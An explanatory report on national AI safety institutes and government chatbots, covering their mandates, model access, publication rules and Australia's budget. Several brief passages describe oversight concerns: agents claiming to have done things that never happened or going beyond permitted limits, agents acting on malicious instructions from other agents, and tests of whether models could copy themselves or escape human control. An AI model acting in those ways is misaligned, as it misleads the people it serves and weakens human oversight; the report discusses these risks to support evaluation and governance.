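# National AI safety institutes and government chatbots: mandates, budgets and who checks public services

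## What AI safety institutes and government chatbots are

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI, researches its risks and advises government, usually without power to compel companies. It focuses mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language for a public authority, or helps the authority's staff. Most new ones run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. Many governments now have both, and an institute's work is relevant to any chatbot that runs on a frontier model.

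### How the institutes began

The United Kingdom set up the first institute. On 2 November 2023, during its AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that its months-old Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that this work would stay in the parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), while safety research and testing went to the institute.

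DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic research and pass information between governments, companies and academics. The department said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

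Other governments followed, and in May 2024 a summit in Seoul produced a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Not all of them had an institute, as the founding statement also covered "government mandated offices". The Australian Government announced its institute only in late 2025, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*.

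Since then, "safety" has been disappearing from the institutes' names. The UK body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that these had always been the team's priorities. That doesn't fit well with DSIT's 2023 paper, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's likely early subjects. The exclusion of bias matters for public services, where unfair treatment is an obvious way for an AI tool to fail. Kyle pointed to other DSIT programmes for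 work on bias.

The American body has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted it to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks" and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition between countries.

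The second change came after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This time there is little sign of new priorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI. On its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, still lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons first among the risks to test for.

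At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the network changed because the science of testing had to keep pace with the technology. The network kept the same ten members, who in 2026 completed a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

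### Five public roles

An AI safety institute is one of several public bodies involved in government AI, and people often expect one of them to do another's work. The examples below are British, and other countries divide the work differently.

| Role | What it does | What it can force | British example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Tests advanced AI, researches risks, advises | Nothing; it needs companies' consent | AI Security Institute |
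| Regulator | Enforces the law in its field | Can investigate, order changes and fine | Ofcom, for online safety |
| Digital unit | Builds shared tools and promotes their use | Controls its own products; may set standards for departments | Government Digital Service |
| Service agency | Runs a service and decides individual cases | Its decisions bind the person, subject to appeal | HM Revenue and Customs, for tax |
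| Auditor | Checks afterwards how a public body spent money and managed risk | Can demand records and report to parliament, but cannot order a repair | National Audit Office |

Official language can blur the line between a safety institute and a regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute has not presented itself as a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it did not wish to impose requirements on developers, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Australia's announcement of its institute is less clear. Ministers wrote that the government would give the institute the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like enforcement, but they named no power to enforce the law and elsewhere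 described the institute as advising on legislation and working with regulators.

The line between the institute and the digital unit, both part of DSIT, is also blurred. The AI Security Institute has helped the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public chatbot, with its safeguards and with red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A minister described this help in March 2026 in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The help is useful, but it does not make the institute the chatbot's inspector. A few weeks of red-teaming is not certification, which the institute does not provide for frontier models either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should not lead public-sector deployment at all, because its technical staff are scarce.

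The service agency is easy to overlook. If the digital unit's chatbot misstates a tax deadline, the tax authority still has to apply the correct one, and its staff will take the calls from angry taxpayers.

### Staff assistants, public-facing chatbots and agents

Governments use three kinds of tool that look similar on screen but differ in who can catch a mistake before it has consequences.

A staff assistant is a chatbot that public servants use in their own work, such as Australia's GovAI Chat, which is in trials during 2026. The Australian Government says staff can use it for tasks such as drafting emails and briefs, summarising documents, finding trends in data and making sense of policies, and tells them to review every response for accuracy before official use. A reviewer who catches a wrong figure can fix it in a few minutes, but one who is tired or does not know the subject may let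 it into a minister's brief under an official's name, and later readers will not know that a chatbot supplied it.

A public-facing chatbot answers members of the public on a government's behalf. GOV.UK Chat does this inside the GOV.UK app, drawing on the government's published guidance. No official reads the answer before the user does. Someone wrongly told they don't qualify for a payment may never apply, so they lose the money and there is no rejected claim or complaint for anyone to find. Singapore was testing its own public chatbot in August 2026, and officials said it was not a replacement for helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

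An agent takes actions, such as filing a form, as well as answering questions. The nearest American example is America.gov, which the US government launched in September 2026 with Google as technology partner. The portal draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees and deadlines. It cannot yet file an application (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026). Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reported plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027. If the portal then submits those forms itself, it will be an agent, and its mistakes will change official records. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes ways agents can fail, such as processing the wrong refund, claiming to have done something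 that never happened, or going beyond permitted limits. Somebody then has to discover the mistake and correct it, which may not be possible if a deadline has been missed.

### One question on its way through a chatbot

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it first finds relevant documents and then writes its answer from them. It works this way because an LLM on its own answers from patterns in its training text, which may be out of date or unrelated to British rules. *GOV.UK Chat*, DSIT's public record of the system, includes the sample question "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR, or Unique Taxpayer Reference, is the number that the British tax authority gives to people who file their own tax returns.

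The question first goes to a router, which classifies what the person wants and selects how to handle it. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls this step vital. Errors can start here because the question doesn't specify whether the person is newly self-employed, runs a company, or has lost a number they already had. In the government's first experiment with the chatbot, false answers mostly followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Earlier messages can also cause errors because the system uses them as context. The government's user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), recommends clearing the chat before changing the subject.

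Next, an embedding model converts the question into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then searches a database of vectors for the official content to find the closest ones. Closeness is often measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos θ = (q · d) / (|q| |d|), where q is the vector for the question and d is the vector for a piece of a document. A value near 1 means that the two are similar in meaning, but a similar page can still be the wrong one. A page on recovering a lost UTR lies very close to a page on getting a first one, and a superseded page can lie as close as its replacement. The GOV.UK team therefore added a second ranking that weights documents by type, so that current and relevant pages rank higher.

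The search returns a small set of passages. These may be out of date, or they may leave out a page with an exception that applies to the person asking. No later step can restore a missing page, so the best the system can then do is decline to answer.

The LLM then receives the question, the passages and an instruction to use nothing else, and writes an answer. DSIT's record describes this instruction as a request that the model ignore its training data. The request makes outside material less likely to appear in the answer but does not remove it from the model. The model may drop an "unless", merge the rules for two groups of people, or fill a gap with something plausible. Evaluators use the term "groundedness" for the degree to which an answer contains only what the retrieved official text supports. This measure is helpful but misses some errors, because an answer can follow an outdated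 page perfectly and still be false.

A safety filter then checks the draft, and many systems also filter the incoming question. These filters mainly screen for abusive, dangerous or off-limits content, so they can block a legitimate question about reporting abuse, for example, or let through a polite answer that contains the wrong date.

Finally, the person sees the answer with links to its source pages. The links make the answer easier to check, but many people will not open them, and a linked page can be on the right topic without supporting the particular sentence. In the first experiment, some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

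Small error rates compound across the stages of producing an answer. If the router, the search, the source pages and the writing are each correct 98% of the time, and their failures are independent, then about 92% of answers (0.98⁴) have no error at any stage. These figures are invented, and real failures tend to cluster on hard questions, but the calculation shows why a good model alone does not guarantee a good service.

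### Testing a model and testing a service

GOV.UK Chat runs on the same LLM as Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic. Testing an LLM has little in common with testing a chatbot that runs on it, so a safety institute may have tested the model without anyone having tested GOV.UK Chat.

The AI Security Institute studies how far leading models could assist a cyber-attack, how well their safeguards hold, and whether they could copy themselves or escape human control. A model could pass all these tests and still give the public wrong information. Suppose a department connects it to benefits guidance in which one page still shows last year's savings limit. The chatbot could tell a claimant that she has too much money to qualify, and she would lose a payment. The institute doesn't test for this kind of error, in which a model accurately repeats an outdated official page.

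The Singapore institute illustrates the same shift with a commercial example. A general model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. High scores on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) do not show that a system is fit for use, because the model may still fail once developers combine it with particular data, filters and conversations. The institute therefore wants evaluators to test the system as users encounter it, with every filter and tool in place, and to ask the kinds of questions users ask.

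The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Its account of the pilot, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, says that connecting a model to existing data and processes adds places where things can fail, while much current testing still covers only the model. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes evaluating a model's outputs from evaluating its effect on what people do. For example, a chatbot could answer a question about a tax form correctly but in a way that half its readers misunderstand, and a check of the text alone would miss the problem.

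The two jobs also require different people. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Judging a benefits answer requires knowledge of the benefit rules, which staff in the service agency are more likely to have than staff in the institute. A system can also pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a chatbot that answers every tax question correctly may use a model with dangerous abilities that no tax question would reveal. When the supplier updates the model, even to a better version, the department has to test its chatbot again, because the new model may treat the same passages and instructions differently.

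## Reading or writing an institute's mandate

An institute's mandate is what its government has told it to do, on which risks and systems, and with what powers. Few governments put all of this in one document, so readers usually have to piece it together from a press release, a web page, speeches and the institute's agreements with companies, which can conflict. For example, Australia's 2025 announcement suggested an enforcement role for its AI Safety Institute. Eight months later, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in a Sydney speech, *AI Safety Forum*, that the institute works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself". The institute now describes its role just as modestly, as giving regulators and agencies technical information, so the later account is the one to plan on.

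A mandate has to settle the institute's functions, the risks it covers, the kinds of system it examines, its access to models, its host department and what it must publish. It helps to consider these in order because the earlier decisions determine what the later ones must provide. For example, a body that writes guidance needs no special access to models, but one that tests them before release can do very little without it.

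### Functions

Testing, research, standards, advice to regulators, public guidance and international work call for different people, and institutes mix them in different proportions.

Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to a laboratory than to a policy unit. It has over 100 technical staff and puts most of its effort into testing and research. It examines leading models before and after release, looks for ways to make them safer, and shares what it learns with policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It also has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers, and it releases many of its testing tools, including Inspect, for free.

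The American centre, CAISI, does more for industry. NIST calls it companies' main point of contact with the US government on testing, and expects it to help them write voluntary standards. It also compares American models with those of rival countries and looks for hidden "backdoors" in the foreign ones. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed supporting the "diffusion and adoption" of AI across the US economy first among the centre's focus areas. An organisation can test a technology honestly while helping to spread it, but readers of the centre's assessment of a Chinese model should know that its mandate includes both.

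Australia's institute aims to test new models and applications, support regulators and agencies, and shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. These three goals touch on nearly every function of a safety institute, but a separate body, the National AI Centre, is mostly responsible for guidance to businesses and the public.

Verbs such as "support" and "shape" make a mandate's list of functions vague. Supporting a regulator could mean sending it a newsletter, or lending it an engineer for three months while it investigates a company. Drafters can avoid this problem by stating what the institute will deliver, and to whom, under each function. For example, "advise the consumer regulator" could become "answer the consumer regulator's technical questions within 20 working days".

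### Risks and systems

Besides cyber-attacks, safeguards and loss of control, the British institute studies whether models behave as their makers intend, how AI might influence people's views, and how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors. The last two topics are broader than the word "security" in its name suggests. Its mandate excludes bias, as the government said when it renamed the institute.

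CAISI's list is shorter. NIST tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control, consumer harm and bias are not among them. The word "demonstrable" matters because a tester can show today that a model writes working attack code, but can hardly show that a future model will resist being switched off.

Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that "SI" (super intelligence) in American documents covers at least as much as "AI", though some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. "Commercial SI systems" therefore includes ordinary chatbots.

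Australia's institute has the broadest mandate. It concentrates on frontier models and agents but also monitors AI's current effects on families, communities and businesses.

A mandate that lists risks without naming the systems to be checked leaves much of an institute's job unclear. "Fraud" could mean checking whether a frontier model can write convincing scam letters, or whether a bank's chatbot gives away account details. Institutes can examine frontier models, products that companies have built on them, or tools that government uses, but most mandates are clear only about frontier models. Australia's phrase "models and applications" could include a government chatbot, but nothing on the institute's website gives it responsibility for one.

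The United States comes closest to giving its institute a role in checking government tools. In March 2026 the centre signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies try out and use chatbots and tools for coding and summarising documents. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will help work out how to measure performance and security in the tasks staff actually do, before and after agencies adopt a tool. MeriTalk reported that the centre would choose the benchmarks and do some hands-on testing.

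Under the agreement, the centre helps with testing. The policy behind it, America's AI Action Plan, calls for federal agencies to conduct their own evaluations with the centre's guidance. The agreement covers a platform for staff, so it gives the centre no duty to check the public-facing America.gov.

### Access to models

Testers can have different levels of access to a model, and the lowest is what any customer gets. If a tester with that access asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium and the model refuses, the safeguard worked that time, but the tester still doesn't know whether the model contains the information, which somebody might extract with a cleverer question. To find out, the tester needs a version with the safeguards reduced or switched off. To judge whether the developer's next model will be riskier, the tester also needs some information about how the company trains its models.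 The tester needs all of this early enough for the company to fix a problem before release.

The American centre has secured much of this by agreement. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Britain's institute also sees leading models before release, and has what it calls privileged access to companies' development approaches. Australia's has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, but its website does not set out what its testers may see.

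An institute's own page can give a false idea of its role in the wider system. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order on frontier models that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The responsible agencies must consult several bodies, including NIST through the commerce secretary, but the order does not name the centre. The centre's page lists cybersecurity first among the risks, so someone who read only that page would think the centre had a larger part in this testing than it does.

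An institute doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The centre has published assessments of several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. An institute with poor access to other models can therefore still publish many reports, so it helps to check how many cover models it could test only with the developer's agreement.

### Publication

Drafters easily forget to say what an institute must publish. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had reportedly told the American centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), went further and said the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress had been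 asking why since August.

The centre still publishes, so "stopped" is too strong. NIST's list of the centre's output includes several later items, among them assessments of two Z.ai models released in June and August, advice on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating AI, and draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. The draft is open for comment until February 2027. It is more useful to ask who decides which results are published.

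The government has been more secretive about the voluntary testing framework that followed the June order. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the government that month, but officials later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

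Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a tester got weapons advice out of a model would help others do the same. But an institute can withhold those details and still publish which model it tested, when, for which risks, and roughly what it found. A mandate could require the institute to publish this within a fixed time, such as 90 days after a test. It should also specify who may grant an exception and require that person to record the reason.

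### Nine bodies compared

The table applies these questions to eight institutes and to the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the law. The rows for Canada, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India describe the bodies as their governments set them up in 2024 and 2025, so some details may be out of date. "Unclear" in the last column means that the body's founding role doesn't establish whether it may check a government chatbot. A department that wants to rely on one of these institutes should get the answer in writing.

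| Body and host | Main functions | Risks and systems | Access to models | Government's own chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Testing, research, grants, advice to policymakers | Misuse, loss of control, influence on people, resilience; mainly frontier models; not bias | Voluntary, including before release | Not mentioned, though it has helped with GOV.UK Chat |
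| **US** CAISSI, in NIST, part of the Department of Commerce | Testing, voluntary standards, support for US industry | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign influence; US and foreign models | Voluntary agreements with at least five developers | Partly inside: helps test tools on the staff platform USAi |
| **Australia** AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing, research, advice to regulators, international work | Frontier risks and present harms; models and applications | Voluntary, under memorandums with developers | Not mentioned |
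| **Canada** AI Safety Institute, in the federal industry department | Research, some of it through national research bodies | Risks of advanced AI | Cannot compel it | Unclear |
| **Singapore** AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | Testing methods, research, policy advice | Models and the systems built on them | Cannot compel it | Unclear |
| **Japan** AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation guides, standards, international work | Broad, including fairness and privacy | Cannot compel it | Unclear |
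| **South Korea** AI Safety Institute, in a state electronics research institute | Testing, research, international work | Misuse, technical failure, loss of control | Cannot compel it | Unclear |
| **India** AI Safety Institute, under the electronics and IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Coordinates research at partner institutions | Broad, including bias and deepfakes | Cannot compel it | Unclear |
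| **EU** AI Office, in the European Commission | Enforces rules on general-purpose models; also supports use of AI | Safety and fundamental rights; mainly general-purpose models | Can demand information and access, and fine companies | Mostly outside: national authorities supervise them |

The EU row differs most in the access column. If a developer stops responding, an institute can no longer examine its model, whereas the AI Office can open a case. But even the AI Office is mainly concerned with the model, so a ministry that builds a benefits chatbot on a commercial model will mostly deal with authorities in its own country.

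The institutes differ more in where they are housed than in what they do. Singapore put its institute in a university and South Korea put its own in a state research laboratory, where it is probably easier to hire scientists and publish papers. Canada and Australia chose their industry departments, which are closer to ministers but also promote companies.

### The Australian institute's first projects

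Charlton called the Australian institute "a national testing capability" and said it was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. In May 2026 Australia also signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise, which should help it avoid some early mistakes. The Australian institute's first report, however, was a study by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The department commissioned the study to examine what happens when AI agents interact and published it in August, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

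Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, where every driver may obey the rules and still end up in a jam. Also, if one agent takes in a malicious instruction or makes an error, the others may act on it, and no organisation can see the whole chain.

How bad this gets depends on who runs the agents. Solomon (2026) explains in *When AI agents interact* that an organisation that owns all the agents can set the rules and watch what happens. When a firm's agent places an order with a supplier's agent, neither firm governs both, so the two need to agree on safeguards and on when to call in a person. On the open web, an agent may meet others with no common rules and no way to check who sent them. Solomon advises organisations in that situation to assume that their agent may be attacked and to limit what it can reach inside the organisation. She also advises them to evaluate interacting agents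 together, because agents that are each safe may not be safe as a group.

The second project is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, leads it, with support from the institute and British partners. It explores how people can oversee and verify very capable systems when there is too much output for anyone to read. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026. He said the work matters partly because a misaligned system which "screens our welfare claims" would be a public safety issue. The research is relevant to public services, but it doesn't make the institute responsible for checking any of them.

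Solomon works for the National AI Centre, and her article shows how Australia divides the work. The institute produces or commissions the research, and the centre, which leads the government's work with industry on responsible adoption, turns it into advice for businesses and the public. This saves the institute's few specialists from writing guides for small firms. The danger is that an organisation that wants businesses to adopt AI also decides how firmly to warn them about it. Her article kept the warnings intact, but the arrangement would be safer if the institute always published the full research, as it did here, so that anyone could compare it with the advice.

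### A narrow remit or a broad one

Supporters of a narrow remit argue first that experts are scarce. Few people can tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and companies pay them very well, so supporters see any time these experts spend on other work as lost. They usually add that developers will show unreleased models only to a body they regard as expert and discreet, and that a body covering only a few subjects can more easily meet that standard. They also argue that a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a test network without help, can be answered clearly, while a question as broad as whether AI is good for society cannot.

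The argument about developers is weaker than it sounds. NIST's list includes a joint British and American test of a model before its release, when both bodies still had "safety" in their names. Developers gave the British institute early access even though it still had its original remit, whose likely subjects included bias and discrimination. They seem to care more about competence and confidentiality than about what else the institute studies, though one case can't prove it.

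Tests can give clear results for more than frontier risks. To test for bias, a tester can ask a chatbot the same benefits question 500 times, changing only the claimant's name or the quality of the English, and count how often the answer changes. The result is at least as clear as an estimate of whether a model could escape human control.

The shortage of experts is a better argument, but it is an argument about money. The people who test a chatbot's answers about benefits for bias needn't be the people who test for biological weapons risks. Adding bias to the remit would take staff from weapons testing only if the government didn't pay for extra people.

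By contrast, Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, starts from harms that Australians already face: apps that make fake nude images, more convincing scams, cloned voices, and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. She also takes the frontier risks seriously. But an institute that studied only those risks would have little to offer people already robbed by a voice-cloning scam, who would still be helping to fund it.

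The need is real, but the institute isn't necessarily the body that should meet it. Charlton divides AI safety into two "horizons". The near one includes children's safety, medical devices and automated decisions about people's welfare, which he describes as the work of regulation, consumer protection and good service design. The far one includes agents acting with little oversight and systems with goals of their own, where the government has to act before the evidence is complete. He says that the two need different institutional capability and that neither should crowd out the other. That sounds like an argument for two bodies, but a consumer regulator may understand the law well and still have no staff who can examine how a chatbot works.

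Weatherall reports that Kate Conroy, the head of Australia's institute, plans to work on immediate harms, especially to the most vulnerable, as well as on frontier risks. Weatherall doubts that A$29.4 million over four years is enough, and that seems very unlikely if the institute intends to test for everything itself.

An institute should probably have a narrow remit for testing and a wider one for advice. It would run its own tests on a few severe risks and give technical help to any regulator with a case that needs it. For everything the institute does not test, its mandate should name the body that does. Britain did only part of this when it removed bias from its institute's remit. It pointed to other programmes in the same department but did not name a body to do the checking. If GOV.UK Chat gave worse answers to people who write poor English, it is unclear who would have been responsible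 for noticing.

### Inside a department that promotes AI

The British, American and Australian institutes all belong to departments that want more people to use AI. A minister who has just announced an investment by an AI company may be unhappy with a report that the company's model is dangerous. Even if nobody orders a cover-up, the press office can hold the draft for six weeks, or reviewers can soften its summary with each round of comments.

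Defenders of an institute's closeness to government usually argue that it brings influence. In Britain the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so a worrying test result can reach the top of government in an afternoon, while an independent commission would have to raise it by letter. The institute also credits its standing in government for part of what it can offer, including support from the Prime Minister's office and priority use of public supercomputers. These advantages matter, especially for a body that cannot compel anyone and has to rely on persuasion.

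Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at the American centre to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, carried by ABC News, critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs both. It receives about $10 million a year and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted only days.

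Moving the centre to another department might not have protected it. By Hsiao's account, the instruction to stop publishing came from the administration, amid a push on national security, and an administration can instruct any department. Charlton argues that people won't use technology they don't trust, which gives even a department that promotes AI some reason to want honest tests. But honest tests can embarrass the minister immediately, while the trust they build takes longer and benefits everyone.

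Moving the work to a security agency creates a different problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for the classified cyber tests and decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements with government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies they would assess. The extra step would take time and money, and government would still make the final decision, but a second group of experts would have seen the evidence.

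The host department matters less than the rules that protect the institute inside it. It would help if the director had a fixed term and the minister could remove them only for stated reasons, if the institute could publish summaries without the minister's approval, and if an outside panel could read the unpublished results. An institute with these protections can report bad news even if it shares a building with the adoption team, and a separate building won't help much without them.

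A mandate should also address independence from companies. Several of the British institute's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which is probably part of why they are good at the job. The mandate can limit conflicts of interest through ordinary rules on shareholdings and on how soon someone may test a former employer's model.

### How a mandate goes wrong

Some mandates require an institute to test new models without giving it the access it needs. Testers may see a model only on the day it is released to the public, or only with every safeguard switched on. In the second case, they report how often the model refuses requests, and readers mistake this for a report on what the model can do. The mandate should specify what happens when a developer refuses access. At a minimum, the institute should be free to publish a list of the models it asked for and did not get. This would cost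 nothing, and companies would dislike being listed.

Some mandates grow without new money. The American centre agreed in March 2026 to help test tools for federal agencies, and in May to test the models of three more developers. By autumn it had also assessed new Chinese models, on a budget about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Each task is sensible, but together they leave very little money for any one of them. Institutes usually first cut the slow work that nobody asks about, such as retesting a model after an update. One defence is to require any minister who adds a task to identify either the funding for it or the task it replaces.

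The third failure comes after the work is done, when a department can ignore the advice without explaining why. The Gradient report recommends that organisations test their agents together, and Solomon's guidance repeats this only as a step they can take. Voluntary advice is useful, especially when the evidence is new, but for serious findings about a public service, a mandate can require the department concerned to reply publicly within 60 days, saying what it will change or why it will change nothing. The department can still refuse, because the institute gains no power to give orders.

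Most of this can go into a few sentences. Take the Australian goal to "analyse and test new AI models and applications". A tighter version, invented here with invented numbers, might read:

> The institute will test at least six frontier models a year for cyber and biological misuse, before release where the developer agrees, and will name any developer that declines. It will publish a summary of each test within 90 days. On request, it will advise departments on testing their own chatbots, but each department remains responsible for checking the chatbots it runs.

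This version is less inspiring than the original, but an auditor could tell after a year whether the institute had carried it out. A department that runs a chatbot would also know from the last sentence not to wait for the institute to inspect the chatbot.

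## Working out what an institute's budget buys

An institute with a mandate to test six frontier models a year can do so only if its budget is large enough. This is rarely easy to check from announcements, because ministers tend to give one large figure for several years without saying how much the institute will get each year or how much of the money an earlier government had already promised.

Simple arithmetic can give a reader a rough idea of what an institute's budget buys. The first step is to divide the figure in a budget document by the exact number of years it covers, which gives the annual funding. The next is to subtract any money that was announced earlier or belongs to another body, and to find out how much of the rest goes on staff, computing and grants to outsiders. Currency conversion should come last and carry a date, because exchange rates change and a converted figure is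 hard to trace back to its source.

### Australia, year by year

The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* provides A$29.8 million for its AI safety institute over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, gave no figure when he announced the institute in November 2025, a few weeks before that budget update. He said in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025) that it would be "funded to do its job properly" and left the amount to the update.

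The official total is A$29.8 million, and DISR, the industry department that hosts the institute, used the same figure in a table for the Senate. Dudley-Nicholson's Australian Associated Press report, *AI on a budget*, gave A$29.9 million, which is the sum of the four yearly amounts after rounding. Weatherall gave A$29.4 million. Rounding four numbers to one decimal place can shift their sum by at most A$0.2 million, so it can't explain Weatherall's figure, which looks like a mistake.

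A$29.8 million over four years is about A$7.5 million a year. The table shows how many staff that would pay for at an invented cost of A$250,000 per person, which covers salary, pension contributions, equipment and office space. The last column sets aside an assumed 30% of the money for computing, contracts and travel.

| Financial year | Budget (A$m) | Staff if all the money pays for people | Staff if 70% does |
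|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 3.6 | 14 | 10 |
| 2026–27 | 10.5 | 42 | 29 |
| 2027–28 | 7.8 | 31 | 22 |
| 2028–29 | 8.0 | 32 | 22 |
| Four-year average | 7.5 | 30 | 21 |

These are estimates, not the institute's real staff numbers, and they depend heavily on the assumed cost per person. If a machine-learning specialist costs A$350,000, the average in the last column falls from 21 people to 15.

The institute's first-year budget, which critics often quote, understates its size. Press reports give the figure as A$3.5 million, and the budget paper gives it as A$3.6 million. The Australian financial year starts in July and Ayres expected the institute to open early in 2026, so the money covered six months of work at most. That is about A$7 million a year, close to the later budgets.

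Funding falls by a quarter in the third year, 2027–28, from A$10.5 million to A$7.8 million, and stays near that level. If the second year's funding includes one-off purchases such as secure computers, the institute can absorb the fall without cutting jobs. If it doesn't, the institute will have to shrink just as its first recruits become useful. The budget paper gives no reason for the second-year peak, so a senator could usefully ask about it.

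The permanent funding after 2028–29 is a strength because it lets the institute offer permanent jobs. But the funding is flat, and if it stays at A$7.9 million while wages rise by 3% a year, the institute can afford about one-seventh fewer staff after five years.

### New money and old money

The budget paper describes the institute's funding as building on a 2024–25 measure called *Supporting Safe and Responsible AI*. InnovationAus reported that the AI package in that earlier budget came to about A$40 million, including A$21.6 million over four years to move the National AI Centre into the industry department and A$15.7 million over two years to coordinate policy, regulation and engagement. Neither of these amounts pays for an institute that tests models, so it would be misleading to add the package to the institute's funding and report a total of some A$70 million for AI safety.

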